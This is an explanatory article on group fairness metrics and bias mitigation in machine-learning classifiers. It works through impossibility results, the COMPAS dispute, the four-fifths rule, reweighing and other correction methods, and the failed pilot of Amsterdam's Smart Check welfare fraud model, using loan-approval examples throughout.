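Take a group of n people with base rate p. The model approves n × p × TPR people who would repay and n × (1 − p) × FPR people who would default. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of bad approvals for each good one. Precision also determines that number. At a precision of 80%, for instance, there are 20 bad approvals for every 80 good ones. Therefore:

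[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − precision) / precision

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's equation, though she writes the true positive rate as one minus the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The right-hand side is 30% for group A (1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 10% for group B (0.67 × 0.25 × 0.6), as in the table.

Suppose two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates. Only the first term on the right differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. A model therefore cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates are unequal. The only exception of practical interest is a model that never approves a defaulter, which has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero for both groups.

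The bank could still equalize some pairs of metrics. If it found a way to approve 32 good borrowers and eight defaulters in group B, precision and the true positive rate would both be 80% in each group, and only the false positive rates would differ (30% in A and 13% in B). Or it could match group A's true and false positive rates by approving 32 good borrowers and 18 defaulters in B. Precision in group B would then fall from 80% to 64%, so the bank would lose money on more of its loans there.

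The same arithmetic explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe, the developer, compared precision. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the program roughly satisfied predictive parity at the thresholds in dispute. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, because the program also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

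Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, but large gaps remained at a threshold of 7. Chouldechova also showed how such gaps can lengthen sentences. For example, if a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rates of two groups are 40% and 25%, people in the first group who would not reoffend will serve about eight weeks longer on average than their counterparts in the second. The equation also holds if policing has distorted the recorded base rates.

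Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups, meaning that in each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 truly have the outcome, and likewise for every other score;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
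- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have the outcome.

They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The loan example shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so the average must be 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Under the two balance conditions, good borrowers have some average score x in both groups and defaulters have some average score y. Group A is 60% good borrowers and group B is 40%, which gives two equations:

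0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Every good borrower must score 1 and every defaulter 0, which is perfect prediction. The same is true for any two unequal base rates. If the base rates are equal, a bank can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score wouldn't help it choose between applicants.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorems apply to human judgement as well as to software. They do not establish which condition to give up, or that any particular gap is unavoidable. For example, a bank with a poor model can often narrow several gaps at once by collecting better data.

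Calibration resembles predictive parity, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.5, and most approved applicants score about 0.9 in one group and about 0.6 in the other. The scores can be perfectly calibrated and still give a precision of about 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

### Choosing a metric

Since a model usually cannot satisfy every metric, the user has to decide which mistakes matter most and how much to trust the recorded outcomes. Fairlearn's guide suggests equalized odds if the recorded outcomes are reliable and both kinds of error matter about equally. It suggests equal opportunity if missing a deserving person is much worse than selecting an undeserving one. If past bias has distorted the outcomes, both metrics are much less useful, and demographic parity may be the better choice.

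The "fairness tree" in Aequitas starts with the questions of whether the organisation will act on the predictions and whether that action will help or hurt people. Saleiro and colleagues regard this as a friendlier way of asking whether false negatives or false positives matter more.

For actions that could hurt people, the user measures wrongful selection with either the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected people who do not have the outcome (one minus precision). Concern about wrongful selection also guided Amsterdam's choice of metric for a welfare fraud model. For actions that help people, the user chooses between the false negative rate and the false omission rate, which is the share of unselected people who have the outcome.

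The choice within each pair can change which group appears worse off. A loan helps the borrower, so the bank should look at false negatives, the people it refused who would have repaid. There were 12 in A and 16 in B. They make up 20% of the people in A who would have repaid and 40% of those in B, so the false negative rate suggests that the model is unfair to B. But they make up 30% of the 40 people refused in A and 23% of the 70 refused in B, so the false omission rate suggests that the model is unfair to A.

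Saleiro and colleagues applied their approach to a project in a large US city that offered preventive help to people at risk of returning to the criminal justice system. The city could help only 150 of about 400,000 people, so the team chose the false omission rate instead of the false negative rate. The false omission rate was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6. For people aged 18 to 25 it was 6%, twice the rate for those aged 36 to 55. By this measure the model was fair to men and women, although 79% of the people it selected were men and 16% were women.

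These false omission rates are a poor measure of the model, however. It selected only 0.055% of the African Americans in the data, so it left out almost the whole group. The group's false omission rate therefore had to be close to its base rate, and no choice of 150 people could have lowered it from 5.6% to near 3.5%. A ratio of true positive rates would have been more useful. With only 150 places, almost everyone in need misses out, so every group's false negative rate is close to 100%, but people in need in one group could still be several times as likely to get help as those in another.

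### Differences that arise by chance

The formal definitions treat each rate as known. Hardt and colleagues state that they ignore sampling error and assume the analyst knows the true distribution. A practitioner has only a sample, which may be small.

In the loan example, the usual 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap in true positive rates runs from about 2 to 38 points. For predictive parity, precision is 80% in both groups, but with only 60 approved people in A and 30 in B, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 18 points in either direction. The equal precision in this sample therefore does not show that the bank's model satisfies predictive parity.

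Real audits have the same problem. The test data in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for an early warning system, included 42 people of unknown gender. The system's true positive rate for them was 67%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), auditors who ignore such uncertainty may mistake random variation for bias, and may overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

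Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a model treats everyone equally and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Fairlearn's guide warns about this and recommends statistical corrections for multiple tests.

Near a cut-off, even a trivial technical change can change the result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined how fairness audits changed when the same models ran under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In the audits with a pass mark of 0.05, 6 of the 17 results whose confidence interval contained that value changed between pass and fail, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the results share records, so the exact proportions deserve less weight than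 the pattern.

Some newer tools report the uncertainty automatically. The toolbox in *meval* (2025) attaches a confidence interval to every metric and lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size. Excluding small groups prevents false alarms but removes their members from the audit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the raw gap, its interval, the size of the group and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If a group is too small to support a conclusion, the auditor should call the result unresolved. If someone suspects harm in such a group, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which facts about a person it uses.

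### The 0.8 cut-off

The user of a metric must decide how large a gap is acceptable. Many toolkits suggest a ratio of at least 0.8, which comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines on hiring. Federal agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest one, and they generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model's ratio of 0.5 would fail this test, and its whole confidence interval, from about 0.36 to 0.70, is below 0.8.

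The four-fifths rule is based on the legal concept of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that toolkits wrongly equate a regulator's screening guide with this much larger body of law. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

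A ratio of selection rates can show a statistical difference, but it can't settle the other legal questions about discrimination. A US court begins with evidence of the difference and of its link to a particular practice. The choice of comparison group can decide the case. In a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn, for instance, the court would have to consider whether to compare them with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The employer can then argue that the practice serves a business need. In lending, regulators may ask whether the bank could have used a less discriminatory model that still served its purposes.

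Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. Suppose a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but chance could easily produce that difference. If a large firm hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

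The rule began as evidence that agencies would generally consider in employment cases, but as computer scientists adopted it, it became a definition of unfairness for any decision about any two groups. One widely used version compares groups with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate, so it cannot detect a disadvantage to the majority and can miss large gaps between minorities.

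Watkins and colleagues examined seven toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested the 80% threshold. The documentation for one of them, Audit-AI, called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" (the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission). Fairlearn was the exception, and its current guide warns that the rule can give users unjustified confidence that they are safe from legal action. The law in other places cannot be reduced to a ratio either. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes demographic parity as only very loosely inspired by US and EU discrimination law, and says that satisfying it does not directly imply legal compliance.

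Aequitas extended the 0.8 threshold to other metrics. By default, a group passes if its rate is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's, whether the rate measures selections or errors. Saleiro and colleagues made the limit adjustable and presented 0.8 as one example, but the same limit is stricter for some rates than for others. If a model finds 95% of the people in need in the reference group and 90% in another, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.95 and the model passes. The false negative rates are 5% and 10%, so their ratio is 2 and the model fails on that metric.

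There is still a good case for a simple threshold. Bellamy and colleagues found that people who tried early versions of IBM's demonstration were overwhelmed by the choice of metrics, even if they knew AI well. The designers also learned from feedback that charts should show in colour which values count as fair. A practitioner who sees a ratio of 0.74 needs some idea of whether to worry. If an organisation sets the limit in advance, its managers cannot decide after the audit that whatever gap they found was acceptable. A fixed ratio also takes little work to check, which matters to a regulator with few staff. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses ratios of selection rates, though it sets no pass mark.

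Leaving the 80% threshold out of a toolkit does not stop people from using it. Watkins and colleagues cite a data scientist who looked for a suggested threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360. It would probably be safer for a toolkit to include a threshold, explain where it comes from, and present it as a trigger for further investigation. A low ratio is then a reason to examine the sample size, the comparison group and the causes of the gap, but a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that the model is fair or lawful.

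## Correcting the training data, and a test of it in Amsterdam

A practitioner who finds a gap between groups can try to narrow it by changing the data before training. Reweighing is the simplest of these pre-processing methods. Amsterdam used a correction of this kind for a model that screened welfare applications, and the correction seemed to work until the city tried the model on live cases.

### Reweighing

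Kamiran and Calders described reweighing in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), along with some blunter options, such as deleting the protected attribute or changing some of the recorded outcomes. Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes only how much each one counts during training:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

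In the loan example from the previous section, 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would repay. Half of all applicants are in A and half would repay, so 25% of the records would belong to people in A who repay if group and repayment were unrelated. The actual figure is 30%, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
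|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repay | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, default | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repay | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, default | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 50% in both groups. The size of each group and the overall repayment rate stay the same. In AIF360, the user names the privileged and unprivileged groups, and the software calculates the weights.

The formula guarantees that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted training data, but a model trained on that data can still approve the two groups at different rates. Suppose the bank's model uses only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and that the people it approved in the earlier example are exactly those with high incomes. In the original data, 80% of high-income applicants and 25% of low-income applicants would repay. After reweighing, the figures are 78% and 27%. With a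 threshold of 0.5, the bank still approves the same people, 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The gap remains because high incomes are still more common in group A.

The weights have a larger effect if the model's inputs include the group or a close proxy for it. High-income applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of repaying in the original data, but in the weighted data the chance is 73% in A and 86% in B. If the bank approved only applicants with an estimated chance above 75%, it would refuse everyone in group A, so the correction would reverse the gap instead of closing it. Models with many inputs rarely change so abruptly, but the example shows why the user has to test the trained model on unweighted data.

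With reweighing, the bank needs to know people's groups only during training, so it avoids the legal problem of using an applicant's group to make a decision. Most learning algorithms accept weights, and for those that don't, Kamiran and Calders suggested resampling, which repeats some records and drops others to get a similar effect. In tests by Bellamy and colleagues, reweighing made models trained on the Adult data fairer with little loss of accuracy, though the results for COMPAS were more mixed.

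### Methods that edit the inputs

The disparate impact remover, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, changes the inputs instead of the weights. It takes one numerical column at a time, such as income, and gives the same value to people with the same rank within their own groups. If the middle earner makes $50,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, both might end up with $45,000. The order within each group stays the same, so the bank can still tell higher earners from lower ones, but income alone no longer reveals the group. The user can also move the values only part of the way. The recorded outcomes do not change, so the repayment rates in the loan data would still be 60% and 40%. Since the method edits each column separately, a combination of columns may still reveal the group. The bank also has to edit each new applicant's data in the same way, which requires knowing the applicant's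 group.

Fairlearn's correlation remover does a similar job with linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships. For each input, it estimates the part of the value that the protected attribute predicts and subtracts it. It also drops the protected attribute. If incomes average $50,000 in A and $40,000 in B, and the groups are the same size, the method subtracts $5,000 from each income in A and adds $5,000 to each income in B. The averages then match, but other differences remain. If incomes vary more in B than in A, a very high or very low income still suggests that someone belongs to B, and a model that can learn more than straight-line relationships could use this to infer group membership. Like the disparate impact remover, the method requires each new applicant's group.

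AI Fairness 360 has two more elaborate pre-processing methods. Optimized pre-processing randomly changes both inputs and outcomes, but limits how much any one person's record can change. Learning fair representations replaces the inputs with a new set of numbers that keeps as much useful information as possible while obscuring which group each person belongs to. Fairlearn offers less pre-processing. In the paper that introduced Aequitas Flow, Jesus, Saleiro and Silva (2024) rate Fairlearn's pre-processing as partial and AI Fairness 360's as complete.

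### Amsterdam's welfare model

Dutch officials had reason to be careful with predictive models. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government had used an algorithm to pick out suspects, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers read each new application for welfare and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. According to the city, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. Officials hoped it would send fewer people to the investigators, find errors in more of those cases and treat groups more fairly. They estimated it would save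 €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Journalists whom the city gave unusual access wrote two detailed accounts of the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the statistical analysis. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, tells the story of the people involved. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned totals for each group. The officials could not reproduce all of their own earlier results, and some figures for the corrected model differ from those in the city's bias report, but both sets of figures support the same conclusions.

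The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and likely proxies for them such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1 and flagged those above 0.56. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

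Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so its data covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but it still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that screening every application with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

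### Four measures of the first model

A false positive in Smart Check is someone the model flags without good reason. Lighthouse Reports compared applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who need no investigation whom the model flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
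| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who need no investigation | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom the model flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |

On three of the metrics, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Together the figures imply that the base rate, the share of applicants who needed investigating according to the labels, was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

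The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted each group to carry an equal part of the burden of needless investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions and neglected the wider effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. It requires only the results for flagged applicants and the size of each group, while the false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applicants did not need investigating.

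The drawback of the false positive share is that it divides by everyone in the group, including people who do need investigating. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and only 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. The chosen metric therefore made the original gap look smaller. The false positive share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

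### The correction

In May 2022 the city examined how the model performed on applications from the previous year. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendencies and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

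The data scientists changed the weights of the training records to correct the model. Among the applicants labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' formula changes the weights in the same directions when the non-Western group has the higher rate of investigation-worthy cases. The city did not try to correct for gender or any other attribute.

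Neither Lighthouse Reports nor *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, names a fairness toolkit, and the city built its own system for testing Smart Check. The Amsterdam case is therefore a test of the kind of method that toolkits contain, not of a particular package. City staff did know the toolkits, as shown by the city's published account of its bias analysis for another model, which helped to prioritise reports of illegal holiday lets. For that model, the staff used the fairness tree from Aequitas to choose their main metric, the false positive rate, and accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. They also consulted the documentation of Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 and settled on reweighing as their mitigation method, although in the end they found other ways to reduce the bias. For Smart Check, the city used a different metric to address the same worry about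 needless investigations.

In the city's tests of Smart Check, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

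The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and the correction widened that gap as a side effect. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes.

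The correction also narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports concludes from this that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition" if base rates differ. The impossibility results only rule out closing every gap completely, so several gaps can still narrow together.

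The Smart Check figures can illustrate this. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, the original model correctly flagged about 21 and wrongly flagged 14. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flagged about 35 and wrongly flagged 18. Suppose better information let it correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 9 per 100 Dutch applicants, and correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag 12 per 100 non-Dutch applicants, with base rates unchanged.

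| Gap between the groups | Original model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 14 points |
| False positive rate | 18 points | 13 points |
| False discovery rate | 6 points | 2 points |
| False positive share | 4 points | 3 points |

All four gaps shrink, and the model becomes more accurate for both groups. Such an improvement is harder to achieve with reweighing, which adds no information about anyone. According to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, a study at the city of Amsterdam completed in October 2020 had already found that fairness formulas do not always work as intended, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

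### The pilot

The city tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, though the city had wanted fewer investigations, and it was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier gap. Because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city had no human decisions on the same applications for comparison.

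In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Members of the team had wanted another year to refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the reweighting can explain

The results for men and women suggest that overcorrection explains at most part of the reversal in the model's bias. The city had weighted the data by nationality, not gender, and in its tests the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. In the pilot, the same model wrongly flagged women more often. The weights had not changed in between, so the difference must come from the applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance. The nationality gap, too, was close to zero in the tests and reversed only in the pilot.

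Chance may have played some part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. These rates are invented but similar to those of the original model. Women would be 1.22 times as likely as men to be wrongly flagged, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.98 to 1.52, which just includes 1, the value for no difference.

The model probably flagged so many people because its threshold was too low. A cut-off of 0.56 may suit data in which more than half the cases are investigation-worthy, but it is likely to be too low for ordinary applicants, few of whom warrant investigation. Consistent with this, Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot, and thought the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the threshold. Standard reweighing could not have fixed it, because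 it keeps the overall share of investigation-worthy cases the same. But a poor threshold does not readily explain why the gaps between groups changed direction. That would also require the groups' scores to be spread differently.

A change in the applicants is a more plausible explanation for the reversal of the nationality gap in Amsterdam. Reweighing calculates its correction from the gap in the training data, and the correction stays the same when the model is used on new people. If the real gap is smaller among those people, the correction can be too large and create a gap in the opposite direction. In a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Vegter tested several mitigation methods on Taiwanese credit data, with different amounts of bias in the training and test sets, and on Dutch census data from two periods. The methods were tuned to the bias in the training data and could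 not adjust when the test data had more or less of it. This fits the reversal in Amsterdam, but it does not prove that the real gap was smaller among the 2023 applicants.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how accurate the labels were. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 50 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants have serious errors in their applications. Caseworkers find 40 of the 50 in each group, but they also investigate 45 Dutch and 27 non-Dutch applicants who have done nothing wrong. In the resulting files, 47% of the investigated Dutch applicants and 60% of the investigated non-Dutch applicants have a problem, although serious errors are equally common in both groups. A model trained on these files would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. Amsterdam's caseworkers did wrongly flag Dutch people more often, so this could be why the first model had the opposite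 bias, but the published evidence cannot confirm it.

If that is what happened, it was reasonable to remove the link between nationality and outcome from the training data. But the files would look the same if non-Dutch applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them. Reweighing would change the data in the same way in both cases, although in the second case clearer forms might be a better remedy.

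In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Hilde Weerts (2026) argues that most mitigation methods adjust a metric without regard to what caused the gap between groups, which can make them useless or even harmful. If past decisions were prejudiced, for example, equalising the error rates may not help the right people, because the data do not show which decisions were wrong. A method can also equalise error rates without helping anyone, by making more mistakes about the better-off group.

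Weerts recommends finding the cause first. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the organisation can collect more data on that group or look for inputs that are more informative about it. If the labels come only from people whom officials chose to inspect, the organisation usually needs to inspect a random sample as well. Weights can sometimes help too, but they would have to correct for who was inspected, which is a different calculation from Kamiran and Calders'. If people are flagged because they did not know about a rule, the organisation can explain the rule to them. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector said they used the standard mitigation methods, and several were reluctant to. The sample is too small to show how common the methods are, but it suggests that Amsterdam's use of reweighting was unusual.

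These remedies are more burdensome than reweighting the training data. Random inspections, for instance, mean investigating people whom nobody suspects, which Amsterdam was trying to do less. But they would have given the city a much better idea of how many applicants in each group needed investigating, provided that investigators applied the label consistently.

The pilot's failure also does not show that caseworkers were fairer. In an October 2023 letter to the city's audit office, the city executive argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The pilot ended a few weeks later, and screening went back to the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers,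 a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of the objections to the model also applied to caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

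## Changing the training or the decisions, and how the methods compare

Reweighing sets the weights of the training records once, before training, and does not check how the finished model treats the groups. Exponentiated gradient, the in-processing method with which Fairlearn began, trains a model, measures the gap between groups, adjusts the weights and trains again. Post-processing methods change the model's decisions without changing its training, usually by giving each group its own threshold.

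### Exponentiated gradient, step by step

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate model whose fairness gap stays within a limit chosen by the user. For demographic parity, the problem is:

minimise error(Q), subject to |selection rate of group a − overall selection rate| ≤ ε for every group a

Here ε is the limit, and Q is a mix of several models. To solve the problem, the method attaches a penalty λₖ to each constraint k and combines everything in one expression:

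L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − ε)

It then treats the problem as a game between two players. The first chooses the models to minimize L, and the second sets the penalties to maximize L. The penalties have a fixed total, so the second player puts the heaviest one on whichever constraint the models break. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the first player's mix of models is the most accurate one that keeps the gaps within the limit.

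The method approaches this equilibrium in rounds:

1. It uses the current penalties to work out, for each training record, the cost of approving that person and the cost of refusing them.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm trains the model with the lowest total cost.
3. The method measures that model's gaps, then raises the penalties on the constraints it breaks and lowers the others. The penalties depend exponentially on the gaps added up so far, hence the name.
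4. It averages the models and penalties from all rounds, and stops when neither player could gain more than a small set amount.

In the loan example, groups A and B are the same size, so the penalties reduce to a single number s. Approving someone in A, the group with more approvals, adds a penalty of s, and approving someone in B subtracts s.

| Records | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Weight if s = 0.2 |
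|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repay | s | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group A, default | 1 + s | 0 | 1.2 |
| Group B, repay | −s | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group B, default | 1 − s | 0 | 0.8 |

Each record's weight is the difference between its two costs. With a surcharge of 0.2, the weights have the same proportions as those from reweighing. Reweighing sets its weights once, whereas exponentiated gradient keeps changing the surcharge until the gap is small enough.

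Suppose again that the model sees only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and that the bank allows a gap of 10 percentage points between the selection rates. With a surcharge below 1.8, training produces a model that approves everyone with a high income, which leaves the original gap of 30 points. Above 1.8, it produces a model that approves only people with low incomes, which reverses the gap. No single surcharge brings the gap within the limit, so the method goes back and forth around 1.8 and returns a mix of the two models. The bank would use the first model for about two thirds of applicants and the second for the rest. The gap would be 10 points on average, but accuracy would fall from 77% to 59%.

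The method would be much more accurate if the model could also see each applicant's group. It would approve everyone with a high income, and it would approve low-income applicants in group B two times in seven. The gap would again be 10 points, but accuracy would be 72%. Agarwal and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method does not need people's groups at decision time, and the example shows how much accuracy a bank might lose by leaving them out. The loss is usually smaller for a model with many inputs, since it has more ways to adjust.

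The bank draws one model at random from the mix for each application, so two people with identical records can get different answers. According to *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness constraints for imbalanced data, the software must also store every model in the mix, which is less feasible for very large models. Fairlearn's grid search avoids both problems by trying a range of fixed penalties for unfairness and keeping the single model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, it has to vary only one number for demographic parity. With four groups, it has to vary three, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation. Neither method can enforce predictive parity, because the constraints cannot be defined over the people a model approves while the method is still choosing that model.

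Agarwal and colleagues tested exponentiated gradient on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupations, and found that it generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and post-processing. But they gave every method the protected attribute as an input, so the results do not show how well exponentiated gradient works without it.

A more common problem is that a model fits its training data too closely. If it makes no errors there, its error rates are equal for all groups and the method has nothing to correct. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *OxonFair* with Fairlearn's method and the equal opportunity metric. A decision tree trained on the Adult data was 100% accurate on the training records and had no gap between groups, but it had a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new records. Two other types of model had gaps of 7.5 and 11.8 points on new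 records.

AI Fairness 360 includes another in-processing method, adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. It trains two models together. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model to be accurate while making the adversary less accurate. If the adversary does no better than chance, the first model's predictions reveal little about a person's group.

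### Different thresholds for different groups

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues needs only the model's output and each applicant's group, so a bank can use it even on a model it has bought. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the method chooses four probabilities: for each of the two groups, the chance of approving someone the model approved and the chance of approving someone the model refused. The error rates are linear functions of these probabilities, so a linear program, a standard optimisation technique, can find the most accurate combination that satisfies equalized odds.

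For the original loan model, the best solution is to randomly withdraw one in six approvals in A and randomly approve one in six refused applicants in B.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 66.7% | 60% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 70% | 78% | 71.7% |

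The model now satisfies equalized odds but no longer satisfies predictive parity. Overall accuracy falls from 77% to 70.8%, and the bank makes 25 bad loans instead of 18.

Much of this loss comes from choosing people at random. If the bank had scores, it could lower the threshold for group B and approve the highest-scoring refused applicants first. If eight of the next 20 would repay, approving all 20 would make B's error rates match A's, as in the earlier example, without changing any decision in A. Overall accuracy would be 75%. Fairlearn's version of the method, ThresholdOptimizer, uses scores this way, while AI Fairness 360's version changes yes-or-no decisions.

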